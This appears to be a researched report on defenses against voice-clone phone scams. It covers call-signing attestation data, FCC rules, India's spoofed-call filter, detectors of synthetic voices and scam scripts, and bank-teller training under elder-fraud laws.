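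No attestation level shows that a caller is honest. A scammer who rents a number and calls from it meets all three conditions for level A, as long as the carrier knows who they are. The signature also can't show whether a voice is cloned, because the carrier signs the token while setting up the call, before anyone has spoken.

A signature is weaker evidence of the right to use a number than it seems, because the industry standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a legitimate right. The standard's only caution is that a carrier's reputation may depend on how strict it is.

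### How many calls arrive signed

The newest monthly figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-blocking software. They cover calls that hundreds of its carrier customers receive from other carriers, so they may not represent all US traffic. According to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of these calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus has seen. The share was 38.0% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and 44.4% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*.

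TransNexus also estimates what percentage of calls at each level are robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recorded message. The last column below is the product of the two TransNexus percentages.

| Level, August 2026 | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level | Robocalls per 10,000 calls of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
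| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

A call at level C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one at level A. But level A had so many more calls that it still accounted for about two fifths of the robocalls in the table.

Among all calls, 3.2% were robocalls. Level A therefore roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall, and level C multiplies them by about 2.6. These are weak signals compared with the hypothetical fraud model in the previous section, whose flag multiplied the odds of a scam by 140. They may be weaker still for voice-clone scams, which often involve a live conversation with one chosen victim and needn't resemble robocalls.

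In August, the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. That was down from 89.4% in September 2025, but the ten carriers may have changed.

In 2025, 85% of the traffic between the largest US carriers was signed, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones, according to TNS (2026), which sells call analysis to carriers. TNS attributes the gap to smaller carriers moving more slowly from older networks to internet technology, and it also sells a service for making that move.

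### Why spoofed calls get level A

In the FCC's most prominent example of a false attestation, Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that carried an AI clone of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

Other evidence suggests that the problem is widespread, though most of it comes from companies and trade groups with a stake in the rules. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had level A or B. That figure combines level A, which is false on such a call, with level B, which may be accurate because a carrier at level B doesn't vouch for the number. TNS looked at calls from invalid numbers, which nobody should be able to use. In the first half of 2025, certain top carriers gave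 level A to about 8% of these calls, and other carriers gave it to 57%.

Some carriers are careless or complicit. They earn money from call volume, so turning customers away reduces their revenue. Other carriers lack the information they need. A business may get its numbers from one carrier and place its calls through another, which has no record of who holds the numbers. Or a carrier may sell service to a reseller, which sells it to another reseller, and only the last reseller deals with the caller.

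### Calls that the system doesn't cover

Older phone networks can't carry the signature, so a signed call loses it if it crosses one of them on its way to the grandparent. The FCC is concerned that some carriers choose such routes on purpose. Current rules require only the first intermediate carrier to sign a call that arrives unsigned, and that carrier usually has no relationship with the caller.

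Calls from abroad have a similar weakness. The US carrier that receives a call from a foreign network can sign it at level C, which shows where the call entered the country but doesn't verify the caller's number. Many legitimate calls also arrive this way, including those from relatives on holiday.

A gang can avoid level C with a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and turns internet calls into ordinary mobile calls. To the mobile carrier, each call seems to come from one of its own subscribers. TNS reports that scammers use these devices to get level A for fraudulent calls. The gang can be overseas, as long as the box is in the United States.

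Renting real numbers is simpler. The FCC says scammers obtain large quantities of numbers to get around robocall defenses. Scammers who do this don't need to spoof, and they can drop a number as soon as people start complaining about it.

Calls made entirely inside a messaging app don't use this system, so no phone carrier attests to them.

Blocking every call without level A would stop many of these calls, but it would also stop about two thirds of the traffic in TransNexus' August figures. Too many honest calls lack a signature for a missing signature alone to justify blocking.

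### Following a call back to its source

After a scam, investigators can still try to trace the call to its source. In a traceback, they give the recipient's carrier the time of the call and the calling and called numbers, and ask which carrier passed it the call. They then ask that carrier the same question, and continue until they reach the carrier whose customer placed the call. The Industry Traceback Group runs this process under FCC oversight.

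Carriers must answer each traceback request within 24 hours, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Tracing a call through five carriers would take five days if each used the full 24 hours, while the mule account in the previous section's timing example received its last payment after seven hours. A valid signature can shorten the search because it identifies the carrier that signed the call. At level A or B, that carrier should have the caller's account, but at level C the signature may identify only the company that let the call into the country.

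Traceback could still help link victims who were called from different numbers. Suppose two parents report kidnapping hoaxes, and both calls lead to the same account with an internet telephone service. The service could close the account and use its call records to help warn others who haven't paid yet. This would work only if someone requested a traceback for a single call to a private home, and much of the present system aims at bulk calling. The rule on checking other carriers, for example, covers only those that send a "high volume" of illegal traffic.

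So far, the clearest results have been against carriers rather than gangs. In November 2026 the FCC cut off eight carriers that had failed to answer several traceback requests, and gave all other carriers two days to stop accepting their calls. On September 2, the FCC (2026) had removed 14 others from its Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers must describe what they do about illegal calls, because they hadn't corrected their entries. Mintz describes similar removals in 2025, after which the companies needed approval from two FCC offices to return.

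Identifying a bad carrier doesn't guarantee that others will refuse its calls. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC that repeated tracebacks had led to SK Teleco while other carriers kept delivering its scam calls. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analyzed. The FCC's database lists nearly 11,000 companies. If ZipDX's sample is typical, targeting a small number of carriers could be an effective way to block bulk scams, but the sample may contain few calls from gangs that pick their victims one at a time.

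### What the FCC has proposed and adopted

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the FCC made several proposals to improve what carriers know about callers and what they pass on.

The October proposal would require a carrier that marks a call as level A on the recipient's phone to also send verified information about the caller's identity. This could expose someone who claims to be from a bank but has registered the number as a private person. It would do less against a fake lawyer, since a gang could register a company with a name that sounds like a law firm's and have the phone display it.

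In April the FCC proposed requiring carriers to collect and keep a customer's name, physical address, government ID number and another phone number when starting or renewing service, as Bode (2026) reports on the technology site Techdirt. He argues that the plan would mainly undermine privacy, and 16 groups have objected to it. The checks would make throwaway numbers harder to get, but a gang that can rent other people's bank accounts may also be able to rent their identities for phone service.

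The May proposal is the most important one for call signing. The commissioners approved it for public comment by three votes to none, with support from the American Bankers Association, according to the association's own ABA Banking Journal (2026). It would change the system in four main ways:

- **Upstream carriers.** Before accepting another carrier's calls, a carrier would have to find out who owns it, where it operates and whether regulators have investigated it. It would then have to monitor the traffic and act on problems. The duty would cover all illegal calls, without the present limit to high volumes.
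- **Evidence for level A.** A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which Lingo accepted, would no longer count. A carrier could give level A if it had assigned the number itself, or if a provider that buys service from it presented a certificate from the carrier that did. The FCC asks whether to allow other kinds of proof.
- **Resellers.** A company that sells service directly to callers would have to choose the attestation for their calls, even if another carrier places them on the network.
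- **Unsigned calls.** Carriers would have to block unsigned internet-based calls at every point on the route, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

These changes would make level A a better guide to whether a number is genuine, but they wouldn't stop a scammer who calls from a number that a carrier assigned to them. The FCC also asks whether stricter standards would justify a ban on blocking level A calls or labeling them as spam. In the case of voice-clone scams, such a ban would be a mistake because it would protect gangs that call from properly rented numbers.

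None of these proposals appears to have become a rule by early December 2026. The upstream and attestation rules would generally take effect at least a year after publication, so carriers probably won't have to follow them before 2028. In September the FCC also proposed a scorecard of how well carriers tackle illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*).

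The rules the FCC has adopted since October 2025 mostly concern access to phone numbers. In December 2025, the FCC decided that every internet telephone provider with direct access to numbers must certify that it follows the robocall rules, a requirement that had applied only to new applicants. The FCC (2026) published the final rule on February 17. In November 2026, it added national security certifications and a stricter authorization process, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. It also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US numbers, according to Mack's *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026). A scam gang doesn't need direct access, because it can rent a number from any provider that accepts it as a customer.

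### India's filter for calls from abroad

India blocks one kind of spoofed call without relying on signatures. Since October 17, 2024, a national system has looked for calls that arrive from abroad but display an Indian mobile number. The network can detect that the route and the number don't match, so it needs no help from the foreign carrier.

In a written reply to parliament, India's Ministry of Communications (2026) credits the system with blocking 13.5 million calls in 24 hours and reducing spoofed calls of this kind by nearly 99%. These are the government's own figures, and they count calls rather than scams. Some gangs may have switched from displaying Indian numbers to calling from foreign ones, or put SIM boxes inside the country. The switch to foreign numbers would still help people who are wary of them, but fraud could have fallen by much less than 99%.

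A filter like this also has to let through real customers who are traveling. If a daughter calls home from Thailand, the call arrives from abroad showing her Indian number. Her mobile carrier can check whether her phone is connected to a foreign network at that moment. In the United States, a filter would also have to allow for companies whose overseas call centers display their American numbers with permission. It could start with personal mobile numbers, since a gang would spoof those to pose as a relative.

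### How the three cases would fare

In Case A, suppose the gang rents a local number from an internet telephone service under the name of a small company. The service assigned the number and can identify its customer, so it correctly gives the call level A attestation. The grandparent sees an unfamiliar number, perhaps marked as verified, and hears what sounds like their grandson explain that he is using the lawyer's phone. The mark may do harm if the grandparent thinks it means someone has checked the caller. Under the October proposal, the phone would also display the company's name, which would fit the story.

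In Case B, the gang could instead spoof the daughter's own number. The parent's phone would match it to the contact list and display her name, and the parent would then hear her cloned voice. Caller authentication is most useful here, because the number itself is faked. If carriers followed the rules, this call could not get level A. An Indian-style filter could block it before the phone rang if it came from abroad while the daughter's phone was connected at home. Without a filter, the call would probably go through, since carriers deliver so many legitimate calls below level A.

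The parent could also hang up and call the daughter's number. Spoofing changes only the number on the screen, so the return call would go to her real phone. This is why the man on the line tells the parent not to hang up.

Case C is similar if the caller displays the director's number. A carrier that serves both the director and the clerk may be able to see that the call didn't come from the director's line, and the company could ask it to block or label such calls. But if the caller uses a messaging app, or rents a number and says the director has a new phone, there is no false number to detect, and the clerk's best check is still to call the director on a known number.

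## Call patterns and call audio as evidence of a scam

A signature concerns only the number, but companies can also look for evidence in the call itself. A carrier can compare call records across millions of subscribers, though this mostly exposes callers who phone many people. Call audio contains the words and the voices, so it could in principle expose a scam on its first victim. But to use it, software has to listen to a private conversation, which raises questions of consent and wiretap law.

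### How carriers score phone numbers

A carrier can score each phone number by how closely its call pattern resembles those of known scam numbers. The software tracks how many different people are called from the number in an hour, how many answer, how long they stay on the line and whether anyone calls back. Most people both make and receive calls, often with the same few contacts. Scammers running a mass campaign may call thousands of strangers from one number, keep most of them on the line for a few seconds and never receive a call. The carrier can train a model on numbers that customers have reported, then use its scores to label calls as likely spam or block them. Because scammers can spoof numbers, the carrier also needs to look at which company sent the calls.

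Accuracy figures for such models can be worthless. *An Efficient Machine Learning-based Framework for Detection and Prevention of Frauds* (Hegde and Shah, 2026) reports 99.9% accuracy on the call records of 101,174 customers. But Hegde and Shah created artificial fraud cases by blending real ones before they separated the training data from the test data, so the model may have trained on near-copies of its test cases. They also report results for 300,000 test cases, about three times the number of customers in the dataset.

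A study of real traffic is more informative. Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026), in *Robocalls*, used a honeypot of more than 100,000 phone numbers that belonged to their employer, the communications company Infobip. They never advertised the numbers or called anyone from them, so nearly every incoming call was unwanted. Between June 2025 and February 2026, with some pauses, the honeypot received 9.7 million calls to numbers in 65 countries. The researchers analyzed the records of 8.7 million, which displayed about 574,000 different caller numbers. US numbers received an average of about 690 calls each, and numbers elsewhere about four. About 90% of calls displayed a number from the recipient's country, which the researchers take as a sign of spoofing.

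The busiest 1% of caller numbers made 24% of the calls, while half of all caller numbers made five calls or fewer. Blocking that 1% would therefore stop many calls but leave most of the traffic. Callers also seem to adapt. When the honeypot began answering with a recorded warning, calls fell, sometimes to a tenth of their previous number. The researchers suspect that the callers' software recognizes answering machines and avoids those numbers.

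Carriers report flagging or blocking large numbers of calls. Altwlkany and colleagues cite O2 in Britain, which flags over 50 million suspected scam calls a month with AI software, and SK Telecom in South Korea, which says it blocked 250 million spam and scam calls in 2025. Telefónica in Spain reports almost half a million a day. These totals don't show how many legitimate calls the carriers blocked by mistake, or how much money the blocking saved people.

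### What customer reports add

Phone customers in Britain, the United States and several other countries can use the number 7726, which spells SPAM on a keypad, to report suspicious texts and calls. For *An Overview of 7726 User Reports*, Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek (2025) obtained 1.35 million reports that customers of one large British carrier made over four months in 2024. They set aside 129,467 reports about calls and a smaller number that contained only a web address. The remaining 1.2 million reports concerned 530,555 different texts, which they sorted with keyword searches, a malware-checking service and the language model GPT-4o.

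| Type of text | Different texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scam | 213,659 | 40% |
| Marketing | 186,325 | 35% |
| Unclear, with a link | 123,428 | 23% |
| One-time passcode | 7,143 | 1% |

More than a third of the reported texts were marketing or passcodes, so a single report is weak evidence against a number. Some reports may be accidental, because the "delete" and "delete and report" buttons are next to each other on some phones. A carrier can reduce such errors by waiting for reports from several customers.

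About 6,800 of the scam texts were of the "Hi Mum" type, in which the sender poses as a son or daughter with a new phone. Half of the numbers behind these texts were still active 29 days later, and for all scam texts the median was 48 days. "Active" means only that the number still worked on the network, and the scammer may have stopped using it. Even so, many numbers stayed in service long enough for a carrier to collect several reports. The numbers also linked different frauds, since scammers used 490 of them to send both "Hi Mum" texts and texts supposedly meant for someone else.

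A customer's report of a scam call is less useful than a forwarded scam text, which contains the scammer's exact words. After a call, the customer can report only the number, which may be spoofed, and what they remember.

### Why one cloned call looks normal

The table compares a mass campaign with the call in Case A and with an honest business that calls many people. The values are illustrative.

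| | Mass campaign | Call to the grandparent | Clinic reminding patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| People called that day | Thousands | One | Hundreds |
| Typical length | A few seconds | 20 minutes | Under a minute |
| Share who answer | Low | The one person answers | Moderate |
| Calls back to the number | Almost none | None | Some |

By these measures, the clinic looks more like the mass campaign than the scam does. A long first call from an unfamiliar number is slightly unusual, but insurers, hospitals and old friends make such calls too. The honeypot study would have missed this scam. To protect the privacy of people who had probably misdialed, the researchers deleted every caller number that appeared only once. A gang that chooses its victims by their relatives would also have no reason to call a honeypot number, which belongs to nobody.

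Better targeting removes some of the evidence in call records. Scammers have traditionally needed many calls to find one grandparent who picks up and believes the story, and the failed attempts leave a pattern. They need fewer calls if software picks households where a grandson's voice is available online. A gang that calls 30 families a day through one internet telephone account may look like a small sales office, and spreading the calls across several accounts makes each one look less busy.

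### Detecting a synthetic voice

Software can check call audio for a synthetic voice or a scam script. The script can reveal a scam even if the voice is human.

Developers build a detector of synthetic speech by training a model to tell human recordings from synthetic ones, using details such as the balance of frequencies. The model scores each new clip, and the operator decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine voices it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

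Detectors of fake speech often rely on traces at frequencies above 8 kHz, which phone compression discards, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025). Two other studies measured the effect of compression and transmission. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz tested detectors on speech that had passed through various codecs, the programs that compress audio for transmission (*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, 2026). Xue, Yi and colleagues sent real and fake speech through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram (*RTCFake*, 2026).

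| Detector | Equal error rate without the change | Equal error rate after compression or transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 36 acoustic measurements | 9.5% | 23.5% |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 4 measurements | 17.0% | 22.9% |
| Xue and colleagues, trained on original files | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| Xue and colleagues, trained on files before and after sending | 4.8% | 6.8% |

The detector with four measurements is more stable than the one with 36, but mostly because it starts out worse. Training on transmitted speech helped much more than reducing the number of measurements. When Xue and colleagues trained the same kind of model on existing public datasets, its overall error rates were between 34% and 50%.

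Compression can also make detectors mistake a real voice for a fake. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* that two AI-based codecs, at low data rates, mainly made genuine speech harder to recognize as genuine. Such codecs, which include Google's Lyra, rebuild the voice with a neural network, much as a voice generator does. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) finds that detectors have had almost no systematic testing on their audio.

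*Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) explains that background noise causes both missed fakes and false alarms. Removing the noise may not help. In *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025), cleaned audio was often harder for detectors than noisy audio, possibly because the cleaning also removed traces left by the voice generator. Calling apps commonly suppress noise automatically.

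Detectors also have trouble with voice generators newer than their training data. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors on 53,628 samples, using recent generators, and found that performance dropped substantially. On a test by the company Podonos, nine of 11 freely downloadable detectors were right only 48% to 63% of the time, where guessing would score about 50%. That result comes from *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper by a vendor whose own detector came first. The vendor has an interest in showing that free tools fail, but the result agrees with the other studies.

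*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that most research has used calm, read speech. In Case B, the daughter's cloned voice is crying, and it may be heard for only a sentence before the man takes the phone, so tests on calm speech are a poor guide to whether a detector would recognize it as fake.

The most realistic test of a voice detector here comes from Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), in which 80 people made real phone calls, playing honest customers or fraudsters contacting a bank. The fraudsters used ten voice generators and either fed the fake voice directly into the call or played it through a loudspeaker. With detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine voices, the best all-round detector caught 88% of the directly fed fakes and 76% of those from a loudspeaker. Realistic training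 data again made a large difference. A small model trained partly on phone calls did better than models about 90 times its size trained only on the usual laboratory data.

These results are good enough for a bank's call center, which can ask a suspicious caller for more proof of identity. Screening all phone calls would be much harder. If one call in 100,000 were a voice-clone scam, even this detector would raise over 1,000 false alarms for each scam it caught. Asking the person on the phone to judge the voice wouldn't solve this. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 listeners identified only 61% to 66% of fakes from commercial generators and from generators built like language models.

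### Detecting a scam script

A script detector usually turns the call into text and has a model judge what the caller is trying to do. Real family calls can also be urgent or involve an accident, so a demand for secrecy followed by instructions to hand cash to a courier is much stronger evidence of a scam.

*Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (Sim and Kim, 2025), a South Korean study, tests whether a small language model can detect voice phishing from call transcripts. A small model is cheaper, and a company can run it without sending private calls to an outside server. The researchers adapted a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 11 criteria, such as an instruction to meet someone and hand over cash, and trained it on scores from the much larger GPT-4o. The model reads a transcript in blocks, scores each block from 0 to 10, and averages the scores.

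The small model reached 100% accuracy on an ordinary test, where the honest calls were everyday conversations and customer inquiries. Sim and Kim then made a harder test of 112 transcripts, whose honest calls included a genuine police summons and a person telling a friend about a scam attempt. With each model at its best block length, the small model classified 94.6% of these transcripts correctly and GPT-4o classified 99.1%. An older language model's accuracy fell from 98.5% on the ordinary test to 56% on the harder one, probably because it had learned to recognize the vocabulary of scams rather than their structure. None of the 11 criteria describes a relative in trouble, so the small model would need new criteria and a new test for voice-clone scams.

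A larger Chinese test gave much worse results. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TeleAntiFraud 2.0*, generated scam calls and honest calls that start the same way and differ only in what the caller later asks for. Three text classifiers separated scams perfectly from unrelated calls but scored only 0.65 to 0.68 against the honest look-alikes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. The researchers also tested large language models and audio models without training them for the task, and 15 of 27 configurations labeled nearly every call in the July set a scam. Two thirds of the calls in that set were scams, so such a model would score moderately well on some measures but be useless on a real phone line.

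Some of these errors may come from the test itself, since ten experts who reviewed samples of the calls agreed with the corrected labels only 79% of the time. The artificial look-alikes are also much more common in the test than in real traffic, so a detector would make fewer mistakes on ordinary calls. But some honest calls that resemble scams are among the most important a person can receive, such as a real call from a grandson who has been arrested.

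### Warning the victim during the call

A warning has to come before the victim pays, so the model by Vo and colleagues scores a call every two seconds. It ranked a scam above an honest call about 95% of the time after 10 seconds of audio, and about 98% after 20 seconds. However, its English test used scripted dialogues in computer-generated voices. A simple model given only each call's length reached 86% on the same measure, so the test seems to contain clues that real calls might lack. On a larger Mandarin dataset, Vo and colleagues' model classified only 71% of calls correctly.

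The first seconds of a call may not contain enough evidence for any model to recognize a scam. In Case A, the call opens with an upset grandson and an accident, which is also how a real emergency might begin. The decisive evidence comes when the "lawyer" asks for cash and secrecy. The grandparent still has to drive to the bank, so a warning at that point would come in time. In Case B, the parent may have the banking app open within a minute of the demand, so an early warning matters much more.

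Google introduced a tool of this kind, Scam Detection, for Pixel phones in the United States in November 2024. Once the user turns it on, software on the phone analyzes conversations and sounds an alert if one resembles a scam. The same month, the South Korean carrier LG Uplus launched ixi-O, a calling app that also checks for voice phishing on the phone itself. Other carriers run their tools in the network. O2 has not disclosed how its AI software works, and the Emirati carrier e& has announced AI software against robocalls, according to Altwlkany and colleagues.

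Most evidence on how these tools perform in real use comes from the companies that run them. A convincing field test would give the tool to a random half of willing customers and compare their losses with those of the other half. It would also count how many legitimate calls triggered a warning and how many people hung up on a relative. Because these scams are rare, the test would need very many customers.

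Whether detection software runs on the phone or in the network affects which scams it can catch. *SENTRY* (2026) argues for detection inside the network, close to where the audio enters, so that it doesn't depend on a person noticing the fraud. That would also cover landlines. But a carrier can't listen to an encrypted call in a messaging app, whereas software on the phone could if the app or the operating system allowed it. Phones have less computing power, though, and the voice detectors that currently work best on new generators need a lot of it. Software on the phone can keep the audio private, but it can't compare different victims' calls unless it sends some data off the phone.

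### Honest callers with synthetic voices

A synthetic voice is not proof of fraud, so even a perfect synthetic-voice detector would flag legitimate calls. Clinics and delivery companies can use synthetic voices for automated calls, and someone who has lost the ability to speak may use a clone of their own voice.

A synthetic voice becomes weaker evidence of a scam as more honest callers use one. Suppose every voice-clone scam uses a synthetic voice throughout, and a detector flags 88% of synthetic voices and 1% of human ones. If no honest calls used a synthetic voice, a flag would multiply the odds of a scam by 88. If 5% of honest calls used one, a flag would multiply the odds by about 16, and if 20% did, by about 5.

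Carriers and phone makers therefore shouldn't block or label a call just because the voice is synthetic. A synthetic voice combined with a scam script is stronger evidence. A clinic has no reason to make an automated call that claims to be from your grandson and asks for bail money. A person who speaks through a clone of their own voice might really ask a parent for money, but a false alarm does little harm if the warning only suggests calling back on a known number.

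The combination can also miss scams like Case A, where the clone says a few lines and a person posing as a lawyer does the rest of the talking. The synthetic voice and the demand for money come from different speakers, so the software would have to judge the conversation as a whole.

### Linking victims by generator or script

Investigators can sometimes work out which generator produced a fake voice. Early methods chose from a fixed list of known generators and failed on new ones, according to *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025). A newer approach estimates whether two clips came from the same generator, even if it hasn't seen that generator before. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) notes that methods for handling unknown generators have mostly been tested on only a few of them.

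Even a perfect match between two recordings and the same voice generator would usually be weak evidence that the same gang called both victims, because thousands of people may use a popular generator. A match would mean more if the gang used a rare or modified program. A company that sells a cloning service might be able to match a recording to a customer's account if it kept records of the audio it produced, but not if the gang ran a downloaded program on its own computer. In any case, investigators would need recordings from several victims, and few families have a recording of the call.

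The script is a more promising way to link calls from the same campaign. Altwlkany and colleagues grouped caller numbers that had dialed the same honeypot numbers within 24 hours of each other, without looking at what the callers said. Transcripts from US callers in the same group had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for callers in different groups. Call records and scripts therefore pointed to the same campaigns, even though the displayed numbers differed.

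Those were mass campaigns that produced many transcripts. When the researchers sorted calls by wording alone, they needed about 50 closely matching transcripts to recognize a US campaign, and 72% of all the transcripts fitted no group. A gang that has defrauded ten families would leave too few transcripts to meet that threshold. A lower threshold would detect smaller gangs but also group unrelated calls. Software that compares meaning rather than exact words should be better at matching calls when a language model rewords the script for each victim. However, many gangs use the same story of an accident and bail, so a shared plot alone is weak evidence that calls came from the same gang.

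Specific details would link victims more reliably, such as the supposed lawyer's name, a case number or a callback number. Unlike a spoofed number, a callback number has to work. About a third of the US calls in the honeypot study included one, and the researchers found 1,513 different numbers. If two grandparents were told to call the same "law office", their cases are probably connected, even if the calls displayed different numbers and neither family has a recording. A carrier could collect these details with a short scam-call report form that asks what name and number the caller gave.

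## Trained bank staff and older customers

In Case A, the grandparent has to go to a bank for the $9,000 and meets a teller who is not involved in the scam. The teller hasn't heard the cloned voice and has no call records, but can see how the customer behaves and ask what the money is for. Because the money leaves as cash, this conversation may be the last chance to stop the scam.

Most training for bank staff, and most of the law behind it, concerns older customers. In 2025 the FBI received more than 201,000 complaints of elder fraud, with losses of $7.7 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Can Advisors Do More to Combat Elder Financial Abuse?* Elder fraud made up about a fifth of all complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center but more than a third of the losses.

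### What a trained teller does

BankSafe is a free online course that AARP launched in 2019 for bank and credit union employees. It takes about an hour. Trainees play the part of a teller, watch videos of real situations, pick out warning signs and decide how to respond.

A trained teller notices when a request is unusual for the customer, such as a sudden large cash withdrawal. The teller or a manager then takes the customer to a private room and asks open questions. A customer with a false story can say yes to "Is this for home repairs?" but may not have the details to respond to "Tell me about the work you're having done." If the answers don't fit, the staff bring in a supervisor, the bank's fraud department, a relative or the police.

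AARP describes how this worked at a Fifth Third branch in Columbus, Ohio. A visibly shaken woman in her 60s said she wanted $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat, and she turned down a cashier's check and a wire transfer. The branch manager, India Pitts, took her into an office and asked about the boat, but she couldn't give any details. After about 20 minutes, the woman began to explain that a "sheriff", a "captain" and a "judge" had phoned and told her she had missed jury duty and could avoid arrest only by feeding the money into a cryptocurrency kiosk.

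The woman was a coached victim, someone who follows a scammer's instructions to hide the real purpose of a payment from the bank. Pitts could test her story because a person who is buying a boat can usually describe it, and most sellers would take a cashier's check. Pitts put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police, then asked her to fetch her phone from the car. The scammer had been on hold for 40 minutes, and the woman began to wonder why a real officer would wait that long. But she was fully convinced only after officers at a police station confirmed there was no warrant.

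AARP chose this story to promote its course, so it doesn't show how often such conversations fail. A scammer could also prepare the victim better, by using a language model to supply the boat's model, price and seller within seconds and having the victim read the answers from a note. The open phone line is harder to explain, so staff should ask whether anyone is waiting on the phone or has told the customer what to say.

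For bank staff, noticing that something is wrong may be the easier part of the job. Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy surveyed 898 employees of five Irish banks for *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse* (2019), and 66.5% had at some point suspected that someone was financially abusing a customer. The survey doesn't show how many of these suspicions were right.

Staff can wrongly suspect customers fairly often without doing much harm if they respond by asking questions. Suppose older customers of one bank make 10,000 large cash withdrawals in a month, and the money from ten of these is meant for scammers. If staff suspect six of the ten victims and 300 other customers, only 2% of their suspicions are right. Refusing all 306 withdrawals would be intolerable, but talking to each customer for five minutes would take about 25 hours across the whole bank. If three of the six victims then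 told the truth and each was about to lose $9,000, the conversations would save $27,000.

### What US law lets staff do

A bank that calls the police about a withdrawal gives out private information about its customer. If it wrongly accuses a relative of theft, it may also be sued. AARP reports that concern about privacy rules often made financial institutions reluctant to report suspected exploitation. It also cites a survey in which 56% of investment advisers who had seen or suspected exploitation hadn't reported it.

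The Senior Safe Act, a federal law passed in May 2018, protects banks and their supervisors, compliance officers and legal staff from liability when they report the suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over. The report must go to the police, a financial regulator or an adult protective services agency, which investigates the abuse of vulnerable adults. The person reporting must have had suitable training and must act in good faith and with reasonable care. The bank itself is protected only if it has also trained the employees who regularly deal with older customers or review their transactions. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Compliance Spotlight* explains that reporting remains optional.

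The act gives an ordinary teller no personal immunity, so the teller should pass the case to a supervisor. It also limits liability only for the report, according to the U.S. Code's *Immunity from suit for disclosure of financial exploitation of senior citizens*. A bank that withholds the cash or phones the customer's daughter therefore has to rely on other laws for protection.

State laws fill some of this gap. In 2016 the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state securities regulators, approved a Model Act for states to copy. It lets investment firms call a trusted contact, usually a relative or friend the customer has named in advance. The contact can help find out what is happening but gets no control over the customer's money. The act also lets firms delay a suspicious payout for 15 to 25 days while they investigate, and regulators can add another ten.

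| Rule | Who can use it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Safe Act | Banks, credit unions, insurers, brokers and investment advisers | Immunity for reporting suspected exploitation |
| State laws like the Model Act | Mostly brokers and investment advisers | Permission to call a trusted contact and delay a payout |
| Rules of FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, since 2018 | Brokers in every state | A duty to try to obtain a trusted contact; permission to delay a payout |

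Most states applied their version of the Model Act only to securities firms, according to Rininger (2023). He lists Delaware, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas, Virginia and Washington as states that let banks and credit unions hold transactions they suspect involve financial abuse, and says Nevada joined them in 2023. Federal regulators have since issued a joint statement on elder exploitation that suggests strategies but adds no new requirements (PYMNTS's *Government Agencies Suggest Practices to Combat Elder Financial Exploitation*).

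A trusted contact could be especially useful against a scam that imitates a relative. If the grandparent in Case A has named their daughter, the bank can ask her whether she knows why her parent urgently needs $9,000 in cash. It doesn't need to know about the supposed accident to ask. She can probably reach her son within minutes and learn that he isn't in jail. Scammers ask grandparents to keep the matter secret from the family partly because a relative can check the story this way.

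### What the BankSafe study measured

AARP tested the BankSafe training course in 2018 with Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology. The six-month pilot covered 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions in 11 states. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* reports that employees who took the course kept $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, compared with $54,384 for those who didn't.

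The trained group saved over 16 times as much in total but 12 times as much per employee. The per-employee figure is the fairer comparison because the trained group was larger. The totals and averages imply that about 1,040 employees took the course and about 780 did not.

Much of the money saved came from one case. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer in the pilot avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist. The comparison group saved far less than that in total, so the case must belong to the trained group, where it would make up about 55% of the savings.

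| | Trained employees | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total saved | $900,915 | $54,384 | 16.6 |
| Saved per employee | $865 | $70 | 12.4 |
| Total without the largest case | $400,915 | $54,384 | 7.4 |
| Per employee without the largest case | about $385 | $70 | 5.5 |

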